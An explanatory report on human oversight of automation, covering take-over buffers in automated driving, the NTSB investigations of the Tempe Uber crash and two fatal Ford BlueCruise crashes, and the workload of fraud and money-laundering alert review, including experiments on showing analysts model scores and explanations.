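takeover buffer = time budget − take-over time

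Fifty-seven people drove a simulator at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway with a crash ahead. Each person took over nine times, with seven seconds to do so each time, in three densities of traffic and with three versions of a memory task. In the task, they pressed a button when a box appeared in the same place as a certain number of steps earlier.

Everyone avoided a collision, but in heavier traffic people braked harder, steered more sharply, felt less satisfied with their performance and thought the risk was greater. The memory task also made them feel less safe, although it did not significantly affect how hard they braked or steered. Performance was best with buffers of five to six seconds, and Liang and colleagues suggest that this may be the optimal range.

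The experiment can't show that slower drivers would do as well as faster ones if the car gave them more time, because everyone had the same time budget of 7 seconds. A driver who took over after 1.5 seconds had a buffer of 5.5 seconds, and one who took over after 4 seconds had a buffer of 3. The drivers with long buffers performed well, but they were also the ones who had responded quickly, perhaps because they were more skilled or the traffic was easier. To find out whether more time helps, researchers would have to vary the budget.

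Liang and colleagues also asked participants how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and those who had taken longer to respond wanted larger time budgets. The researchers used these preferences to create a rule for setting the budget. The car adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted take-over time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. Someone whose predicted time is two seconds would therefore get 8.35 seconds.

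Around its threshold, the rule can give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 would get only 8.4. A formula that rose smoothly with predicted time would avoid this.

The budgets from this rule matched what people said they wanted with an average error 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget. But the researchers had derived the rule from the same people's preferences, and seven seconds was a weak alternative because most participants had found it too short. A fixed budget of eight or nine seconds might have done just as well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in this study drove with the adaptive budget.

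It would also need enough warning to work. A time budget of 10.3 seconds at 28 metres per second means the car has to detect the problem 288 metres away. Liang and colleagues accept that their method does not suit emergencies such as another car suddenly cutting in. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles to give drivers more time.

### Giving drivers more notice

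If more time is available, a car could use it to prepare the driver before she has to act. Pampel and colleagues compared countdowns of 5 and 50 seconds with 16 drivers in a simulator, who could not resume control until the countdown ended. In the minute after the take-over, drivers given the long countdown controlled their speed better and had more appropriate awareness of the situation than those given the short one.

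Drivers also controlled their speed better if they had not been playing a tablet game during the automated drive. But those who had not played were worse at keeping their position in the lane for the first ten seconds. This is hard to explain and, with only 16 participants, may be a chance result. Pampel and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers took up to 40 seconds to stabilise their driving after automation, so drivers may still have difficulty after the countdown ends.

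But a longer warning is not always better. Liang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment on two-stage requests, in which the first signal prepares drivers and the second requires them to take over. People preferred an interval of seven seconds between the signals. At nine seconds, they paid more attention to their other task. Drivers may also treat a very early request as a false alarm.

These findings need not conflict with the benefit of a 50-second countdown. A driver approaching her exit knows why and when she has to take over, but an early warning about an uncertain problem may seem to require nothing of her yet. A car could announce planned take-overs well in advance but give less notice of uncertain hazards. Researchers would have to test both kinds of warning in the same experiment to confirm that this works.

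### Requests and cues that carry information

A request can also contain information about the danger. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, signals that indicated the hazard's direction hardly changed the average take-over time. This is weak evidence against such signals, because they may be meant to improve the response rather than speed it up. If a vibration on the left leads a driver to check that side before she steers, she may take just as long but make a better choice.

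Lu, Happee and de Winter describe an experiment in which a strip of lights showed drivers whether the automation was working and where hazards might be. With the strip, drivers looked at the road more while the car was driving itself. When they took over, they were more likely to steer first and less likely to brake hard. In another experiment, temporarily interrupting people's other task made them take over faster and rate their own awareness higher.

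Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, tried to keep drivers aware of the road without interrupting them. People played the tablet game Fruit Ninja in a simulated automated car, and some felt vibrations that represented events on the road. Pandey chose vibrations because the game already occupied the players' eyes and ears. Those who felt the vibrations answered more questions about the traffic correctly than the others, did about as well at the game, and didn't find the cues disruptive.

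They also looked up at the road less often. This could be efficient, since they already knew more about the road, but it could be a problem if the cues were wrong. People in the flight simulation stopped checking an aid that had been consistently reliable, and drivers might come to rely on vibrations in the same way. Pandey measured awareness rather than how well drivers took over, so his experiment does not show how they would cope with an event the cues missed.

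Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, found that the type of hazard made more difference than what the driver had been doing. People in their simulator took over because of either an unexpected pedestrian or a crash on the road, with no other task, during a conversation or while doing a memory task. With no other task, the manoeuvre took about 15 seconds for a pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for a crash. Neither the conversation nor the memory task significantly changed how long it took.

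Part of this difference may come from the hazards, since even a ready driver may have to wait for a pedestrian to move. The result is therefore poor evidence that distraction doesn't matter, but it suggests that a car should account for the type of hazard when it estimates how long a take-over will last.

Participants also rated the memory task condition as less mentally demanding than the condition with no task. This is unexpected if a second task simply uses up attention. Participants may have found it more tiring to monitor the car with nothing else to do, as many people do in vigilance experiments.

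### Helping after the driver has taken over

Another approach is to check how the driver is doing once she has control. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, point out that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe take-over. A driver can do both while still working out what she is looking at.

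One model simulates a driver who misjudges distances, overreacts to objects that approach quickly and acts after a delay. Her errors in judging distance grow as other cars get further away, up to a limit. The model continually adjusts the size of these weaknesses to match how the real driver steers and uses the pedals. It then predicts whether the real driver's next actions are likely to be dangerous, so that the car can intervene.

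In a test with 41 people, this model identified more of the hazardous take-overs, and did so earlier, than models that did not adapt to the driver. Its estimates also tended to change with the driver's eye movements, which is some evidence that it was tracking their mental state and not only fitting their steering.

Such a system could help a driver who responds quickly but badly, for whom stopping the car after a missed request comes too late. But it would have to decide when to override a driver who has just taken control. If it intervened wrongly, it could block a justified swerve, perhaps one made to avoid something the car had not detected.

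### How far the simulator results apply to real roads

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined took place in a real car. People in a simulator know that they can't get hurt, which may make them slower to respond than they would be on a motorway. Other features of the experiments probably make them faster, since participants expect a request, have often had one a few minutes earlier, and spend only a short time in automated driving. Liang and colleagues issued their requests after 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, which is too little time for anyone to become drowsy or absorbed in a film.

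These biases work against each other, and nobody knows which is larger. The direction of an effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Holding a phone probably slows drivers on the road as it does in simulators, but the figure of 1.33 seconds could easily be wrong for real traffic.

Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 take-overs outside the laboratory, reported by four manufacturers, with times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These are shorter than many simulator results, but if the drivers were professional testers, they would have been trained to expect failures and probably had nothing else to do. Their times would then be a poor guide to how quickly an owner would take over after watching a film for an hour.

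The most useful evidence would be how ordinary owners react to their first take-over request after weeks without one, including owners who never respond. As with the nuclear plant crews, each person can provide only one such observation, so it would take a very large number of people to study the rare cases in which the driver takes more than ten seconds. Manufacturers could collect these data from cars in use, but they would need to record both how quickly the driver touched the controls and what she did in the seconds after taking over.

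## Fatal crashes while the driver was supposed to monitor: Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia

People in the take-over experiments usually got a signal when they had to drive, but someone monitoring an automated car may get none, because she is supposed to notice for herself when the car misses something. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has reconstructed three crashes in which the car did not avoid a hazard ahead and the person monitoring it did not intervene soon enough. The crashes killed four people, none of them in the automated cars.

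### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had modified to drive itself. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the automated system was in control, the road was dry and there was street lighting. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene if the system made a mistake. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, the NTSB reports.

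The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes the NTSB's finding that the system tracked her until the crash but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path". The system changed its classification of her several times. *Blind Spot*, an article about the investigation, explains that the software restarted its tracking with each change and so did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system also did not predict that she would cross, because she was not at a crosswalk.

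The system planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, as if she were standing still. It then identified her as a moving bicycle and abandoned the plan. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually. It was travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) 1.2 seconds before impact. One second later, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, the system alerted the operator, who grabbed the wheel.

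Interior video showed that the operator had been looking down for an extended period, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. At a steady 40 mph, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 2.8 seconds to respond, the average in the experiments with conditional automation, and then braked hard at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped within about 73 metres. The operator could have noticed Herzberg a second and a half later than the sensors did and still stopped in time.

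Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so the operator was alone. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two, according to Fortune. A second operator could have told her to put the phone away, though having two people doesn't guarantee better monitoring. In search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, pairing people did not help them find rare targets.

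Uber relied heavily on one operator's attention and did little to help her maintain it. The company had also disabled Volvo's own automatic braking, which Streetsblog USA reports was incompatible with Uber's self-driving system. Volvo's driver-alertness detection did not work under computer control either. NTSB investigators found that Uber's team in Arizona had no formal safety plan, dedicated safety staff or proper operating procedures, and the company acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be.

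Uber was testing the car because it still made mistakes, so the operator was complacent in looking away for long periods, even if the car had driven well all evening. But Uber could also correct the software's mistake. It later told the NTSB that a revised version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### The navigation screen in San Antonio

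The other two crashes happened eight days apart in 2024, and the drivers were members of the public. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes both. Each driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in a Mustang Mach-E. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, but they still have to watch the road.

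At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, one of these cars was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70 mph. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda, and the collision killed the Honda's driver.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Shortly before, another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid it. The driver of the Ford told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The car's driver-monitoring camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds before the crash.

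| Where he looked | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the road for one second in total and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. People can sometimes recognise a hazard that quickly, but mostly when they expect one. In an experiment that the NTSB cites, half of the driving scenes contained a hazard, and people needed less than half a second of footage to detect most hazards. In another experiment, only 1 percent of scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards.

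Drivers also respond more slowly after a long look away from the road. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, and they crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and did not crash. At the Ford's speed, a car travels 17 metres in that extra half-second.

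The San Antonio driver received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds. The NTSB adds these periods to the four seconds he spent looking at the screen at the end, and concludes he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But the first period must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash, so the total covers slightly more than 30 seconds. The total may also be too low, because it leaves out any other time he looked away between the alerts.

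He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed this, since people in Lu and colleagues' experiment were also poor judges of how well they understood the traffic.

### The phone in Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra, again without braking or steering away, and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing on the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

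According to the monitoring data, the driver of the Ford was looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before impact. But a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records contain no call or text at that moment, though they would not show whether she was using an app.

She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. The test could not show whether the THC was still affecting her, because it can remain in a frequent user's blood long after its effects wear off.

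### How the monitoring failed

BlueCruise follows the driver's eyes and head with a camera on the steering column. If she looks away from the road for five seconds, the car displays a warning on the instrument panel. It also sounds a chime, unless she is already looking at the panel. If she still doesn't look back at the road, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car slows to 10 km/h or stops.

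The system in the San Antonio car restarted its five-second count whenever the driver looked at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96 percent of the time, and never receive an alert. The San Antonio driver looked away for 80 percent of the last five seconds before the crash, and the system still classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

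In Philadelphia, the problem was probably the position of the phone. NTSB investigators tested this by positioning another driver in a stationary Mach-E to match the picture from the crash. When he looked at a phone he was holding at the top of the wheel, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen, but when he looked at the same spot without a phone, it recorded him as looking at the instruments. The camera could not detect an object between the wheel and the windscreen. The test driver was three inches taller than the driver in the crash, so the match was not exact, but the test is good evidence that she could have used a phone there without an alert.

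Stricter rules already exist. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, requires better monitoring for its top ratings:

| | BlueCruise in these cars | Euro NCAP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before an alert | 5 s | 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
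| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Under the European rule, none of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road would have restarted the count, and the three-second limit would have triggered his last alert at least two seconds earlier. This might not have prevented the crash, because he looked away again after both alerts he received.

The camera also did not check for drunkenness or drowsiness. The car had a separate drowsiness detector, but it relied on variations in the driver's steering, so it could not work while BlueCruise was steering.

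### Why the cars did not brake

The NTSB found no mechanical defect in either Ford that predated the crash, and neither had an unrepaired recall or an open defect investigation. As far as the evidence shows, both cars worked as Ford designed them to. Above 65 mph, their cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford in effect gave the system a strict response criterion, explaining that sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stationary vehicle and that sudden braking for no reason could endanger the traffic behind.

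The cars also had automatic emergency braking, which brakes only if the system is very confident that there is a hazard. In Philadelphia, the system combined radar and camera data but did not identify the Elantra as a stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact. The confidence rating was then 0, and emergency braking required a rating of 5. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night.

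The driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard against hitting a stationary vehicle. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but it did not mention that when the car was traveling above 65 mph, cruise control would not slow down for stationary vehicles. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities did not contribute to either crash. Its evidence in San Antonio was that the driver had owned the car from new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and could discuss BlueCruise knowledgeably with Ford. But he could have done all that without knowing about this limit. The NTSB had no information about how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with BlueCruise, so its conclusion about that crash has even less support.

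Automatic braking should improve. A US standard that will apply to most new cars from September 2029 requires them to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph, even in the dark. They must also brake at speeds of up to about 90 mph, but the standard does not specify by how much. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It cites crash data in which the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76 percent at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph. Automatic braking is the kind of automatic response Bainbridge recommended.

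### Alcohol, speed and overreliance

The NTSB named several causes in each crash. In Philadelphia, it blamed distraction and the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and listed speeding as a contributing factor. The shape of the road allowed drivers to see the Elantra clearly from about 160 metres away. A driver who responded within two seconds and braked hard would have needed about 135 metres to stop from 71 mph, but only 69 metres from 45 mph. An alert driver could therefore perhaps have stopped from 71 mph, but with little margin. The Philadelphia driver may have had less than 160 metres, because a car that swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash could have blocked her view.

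BlueCruise made the speeding easier. It let drivers use hands-free mode at up to 80 mph without switching on the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Even with that feature on, a driver could choose to exceed the limit by 20 mph, so the Ford could still have driven through the roadworks at 65 mph.

In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary Honda had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the legal limit. This may explain why he had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, but the NTSB could not determine the reason. Police saw no signs that the driver of the Ford was drunk.

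The NTSB concluded that the drivers in both crashes were distracted because they relied too much on the automation. That cause is harder to establish than the distraction itself. The gaze record is strong evidence that the San Antonio driver was not watching the road, and it does not depend on the crash, so it avoids the circular reasoning Flach warned about. But people also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand, and a drunk driver holding a phone might have crashed without automation. To find out whether automation makes people look away more, researchers have to compare the same or similar drivers with and without it.

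### How typical these crashes are

The NTSB summarises several studies that make this comparison on real roads, including four-week field trials. With partial automation, drivers handled phones and other devices more often than when they drove by hand, and looked away from the road for longer at a time. The NTSB doesn't say how large these effects were. Some of the difference could be because drivers switch the automation on mainly in light traffic, when they would look away more anyway.

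More capable automation may make the problem worse. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did considerably more non-driving activities with a newer system that could steer for longer without interruption than with an older system from the same manufacturer. The NTSB thinks drivers gradually learn which situations the car can handle, such as a straight road with little traffic, and stop paying attention in them. The San Antonio crash happened on that kind of road.

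Reminders do not seem to keep drivers' hands on the wheel for long. In a 2025 study by Mueller and colleagues of systems that require hands on the wheel, drivers received a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. Some drivers may wait for the warning before they put their hands back. A Tesla driver who died in a crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016 had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

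Drivers also differ in what they believe their cars can do. In a survey of owners of cars from one of three manufacturers, 12 to 52 percent, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving while at the wheel.

Most inattention does not end in a crash, and nobody knows how often it does. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of impact. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford had reported 35, three of them fatal.

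These figures do not show that Tesla's system is more dangerous. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data that its cars transmitted automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. A manufacturer that learns of crashes this way will probably miss some. Comparing the systems would also require knowing how many miles people drove with each.

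A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared the crash rates of Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to those of similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. After accounting for other differences, it found no lower crash rate with partial automation. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer hands-free systems. But it gives little reason to assume that partial automation improves safety enough to offset drivers paying less attention.

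### What better monitoring could achieve

In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitoring systems that count a driver's repeated short looks away from the road and can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. It made the same recommendation to Ford for its new cars. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to restrict speeding more tightly. It wants all new cars with partial automation to record what the system was doing and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes, so that future crashes are easier to investigate.

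The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, and regulators have been slow to act on earlier ones. It asked for better data recording in 2017, and NHTSA planned a proposal but dropped it in 2025. NHTSA also missed a November 2024 deadline, set by Congress, for a rule requiring technology to prevent drunk driving in new cars. The European Union has moved faster on distraction, requiring warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

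Better monitoring could have detected what both drivers were doing. But a camera can only check where a driver is looking, not whether she understands that she needs to act. The NTSB cites a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, which found that drivers can see a hazard ahead, such as a stationary car, and still fail to respond because they expect their own car to do so. Such a driver would pass even Euro NCAP's test of attention. She perceives the hazard but wrongly predicts what her car will do, which Endsley would call a failure of projection.

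For this reason, the NTSB considers it more effective to design automation that keeps the driver involved than to rely on warnings. In some systems, the driver and the car share the steering. The car then holds its position in the lane less precisely, and the driver can feel that it needs her help. Onnasch and colleagues similarly advise leaving people some part in carrying out actions. However, the NTSB notes that only systems that require hands on the wheel offer this benefit, so drivers lose it in a hands-free mode like the one used in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes.

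## Reviewing payment-fraud and money-laundering alerts

A fraud analyst gets a new alert every few minutes, all day, unlike the Ford driver in San Antonio, who got two warnings in the half-minute before he crashed. Most of the analyst's alerts are false.

### From payment to alert

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the fraud detector of a large online retailer. A statistical model that combines many decision trees gives each payment a risk score between 0 and 1,000. The software approves payments that score under 500 (82.1 percent of the total) and rejects those that score above about 617 (the riskiest 3.2 percent). An analyst reviews the remaining 14.7 percent, along with some other payments that match rules specific to the retailer.

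If the camera order scores 560, the analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, what the customer is buying, the device's type and location, and the card's history. She can approve the payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

| Step | Who or what acts | Can a person step in? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the payment | Model | No, it finishes before anyone could look |
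| Comparing the score with the thresholds | Software | No, though people set the thresholds beforehand |
| Approving or rejecting clear cases | Software | Only afterwards, if someone complains |
| Reviewing the alert | Analyst | Yes |
| Investigating an escalated case | Senior analyst | Yes |
| Learning whether the decision was right | Cardholder, bank | Mostly for approved payments |
| Retraining the model | Developers | Yes, but long after the payment |

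If the analyst approves a fraudulent order, the shop will probably find out when the real cardholder disputes the charge. It may never find out that she declined an honest order, because the customer may buy the camera elsewhere. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) calls this the selective labels problem, where the shop may only discover whether a purchase was fraudulent if nobody declined it. Analysts therefore learn more about the frauds they missed than about the honest customers they turned away. If developers record every declined payment as fraud when they retrain the model, it will learn to repeat the analysts' mistakes.

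### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector flags 90 percent of the fraudulent payments and 1 percent of the honest ones, and an analyst reviews everything it flags. That produces 900 alerts for fraudulent payments and 9,990 for honest ones, so only 8.3 percent of the 10,890 alerts are fraud. The share is this low because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones 999 to 1.

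At five minutes each, the alerts take about 908 hours to review. An analyst who spends seven hours a day on them can review 84, so the bank needs 130 analysts.

The bank can change the number of alerts by moving the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a payment. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more legitimate payments. The middle row below describes the detector just discussed, and the other rows are invented but show the usual pattern.

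| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Share of alerts that are fraud | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 2,997 | 21.1% | 316 |
| Medium | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 908 |
| Low | 950 | 29,970 | 3.1% | 2,577 |

Lowering the alert threshold from high to medium requires about six more hours of review for each additional fraud flagged, and lowering it from medium to low requires 33. If the bank lowered the threshold without hiring anyone, analysts would have less than two minutes per alert instead of five, and might well miss more frauds than the extra 50 the detector had flagged.

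### Why a backlog keeps growing

If the bank has 120 analysts instead of 130, they can clear 10,080 of the 10,890 alerts that arrive each day. The other 810 join a backlog, which reaches 20,250 after 25 days. If analysts take the oldest alerts first, a new alert then waits two days before anyone opens it. The detector does not slow down when analysts fall behind, so the backlog keeps growing as long as alerts arrive faster than analysts clear them.

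Having exactly enough analysts for an average day is not safe either, because a busy day leaves some alerts unreviewed and the team has no spare time later to clear them. Recovery is slow even with spare capacity. If the bank increased its staff to 135 analysts, they could clear 450 more alerts a day than arrive, and would need 45 days to clear the backlog of 20,250.

A much cheaper way to stop the backlog growing would be for the 120 analysts to spend 22 seconds less on each alert. A manager would see the queue stabilise at once, but might not learn for months whether the faster reviews were missing fraud.

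### Three analysts at a Texas bank

Banks also have to look for money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from. Software flags unusual activity, analysts investigate it, and the bank tells the authorities about anything that still looks suspicious. In the United States, these reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

In December 2021, FinCEN fined CommunityBank of Texas $8 million. According to a law firm's account, *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses* (2021), the bank had only three analysts for money-laundering alerts, and each struggled to review 100 a day. Reviewing 100 alerts in an eight-hour day with no breaks leaves 4.8 minutes for each. An analyst might be able to judge a single camera order in that time, but laundering often shows up only in a pattern of transactions,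 which takes longer to trace.

The bank admitted to major shortcomings in its programme. FinCEN said the bank's failures had enabled criminal activity by depriving law enforcement of financial intelligence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, imposed a $1 million penalty that counted towards the $8 million. The Office found that the bank had failed to file complete and timely reports on about $100 million of suspicious activity, according to BankersOnline's *CommunityBank of Texas fined for BSA/AML violations*.

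A more attentive analyst could not have fixed this, because the bank decided how many people shared the work. The law firm also notes that outside examiners had approved the bank's programme for the five years in which it was deficient. The bank's detector, analysts and independent check may have looked like adequate oversight on paper.

### Do scores and explanations help analysts?

Better information might help analysts who have too little time. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested this with three professional fraud analysts and 1,300 real payments from a retailer's review band. The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, then the model's risk score as well, and finally an explanation of the score too. Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Three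 common methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced the explanations.

Half of the payments in this experiment were fraudulent, far more than analysts normally see. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated it with the same three analysts and the actual fraud rate in the review band, 15 percent. They used 500 payments for each condition, let analysts escalate cases, and added two sets of fake explanations. One set listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. Several of the researchers on both studies worked for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, but the results were not very favorable to explanations.

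| Information shown | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Frauds caught | Time | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Frauds caught | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s |
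| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s |
| Score and random features | – | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | – | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s |

In both experiments, analysts decided faster when they saw the score. In the second, much of the time saved probably came from escalating fewer cases. The score made analysts more willing to decide alone, and the share of cases they escalated fell from 5.9 to 2.2 percent. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each escalation as ten extra minutes of work. If the published averages include those minutes in full, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case, and the score barely sped up analysts' reading.

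The score lowered analysts' accuracy from 62 to 51 percent in the first experiment and raised it from 77 to 82 percent in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to the different shares of fraud, which affect both what analysts expect and what an accuracy figure means. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the first experiment analysts with the score caught fewer frauds and also blocked more honest payments. Chance may have contributed, since each condition in that experiment had only about 100 frauds and the drop in accuracy was of borderline significance (p = 0.08). The score also adds little in these cases, which are in the review band because the model's score is inconclusive.

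Explanations did not clearly help in either experiment. In the first, they recovered some of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score, but not significantly. In the second, they slowed analysts down without improving their decisions, and fake explanations gave similar results to real ones, even though analysts rated the fake ones as much poorer information. Analysts also felt surer with real explanations. They were certain of 36 percent of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24 percent with the score alone, but were not significantly more accurate. So a bank that asked its analysts whether explanations helped could easily get the wrong answer.

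The second experiment could have missed a harmful effect of the explanations. Each condition contained about 75 frauds, and analysts caught around 37 with the score alone but 29 or 30 with any of the real explanations. That difference was not statistically significant, but it would matter to a retailer if it were real. Analysts also always saw the payment details alone first and the explanations last, so practice or boredom may have affected the comparison. The experiment included only three analysts, which is too few to represent the profession.

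### Why accuracy is a poor target

In the second experiment, 85 percent of the payments were legitimate, so someone who approved every payment would have been right 85 percent of the time. The analysts were less accurate than that in every condition. They were still useful, because a missed fraud costs a shop much more than a lost sale.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the payment's value, which covers the goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. They put the cost of blocking an honest payment at 0.8 times its value, assuming that the shop loses the sale half the time and has a one-in-ten chance of losing future business worth three times the payment (0.5 + 0.1 × 3).

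By this measure, analysts lost 9.5 percent of revenue with the payment details alone and 8.9 percent with the score, but the difference was not significant. Approving every payment would have lost about 13 percent if fraudulent and honest payments were worth the same on average. The analysts therefore saved the shop money, even though they were less accurate than someone who approved everything would have been.

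The problem would be worse at the bank with 10,890 alerts, where an analyst who released every payment would be right 91.7 percent of the time. If the bank rewarded accuracy and speed, she would have little reason to read the alerts.

### False alarms and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less carefully to alerts after many have proved false. An analyst at this bank reviews an average of 84 alerts a day, seven of which are fraud. The search experiments showed that people are more likely to miss rare targets, and each false alarm gives the analyst another reason to expect the next alert to be false.

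A reviewer who has seen many false alerts would be right to expect similar ones to be false too, so some of what managers call fatigue may be a sensible use of time. Her haste is harmful if she would also hurry through an alert that looked different from the earlier false ones. A bank could test whether she would by planting known frauds, of both familiar and unfamiliar kinds, among the alerts.

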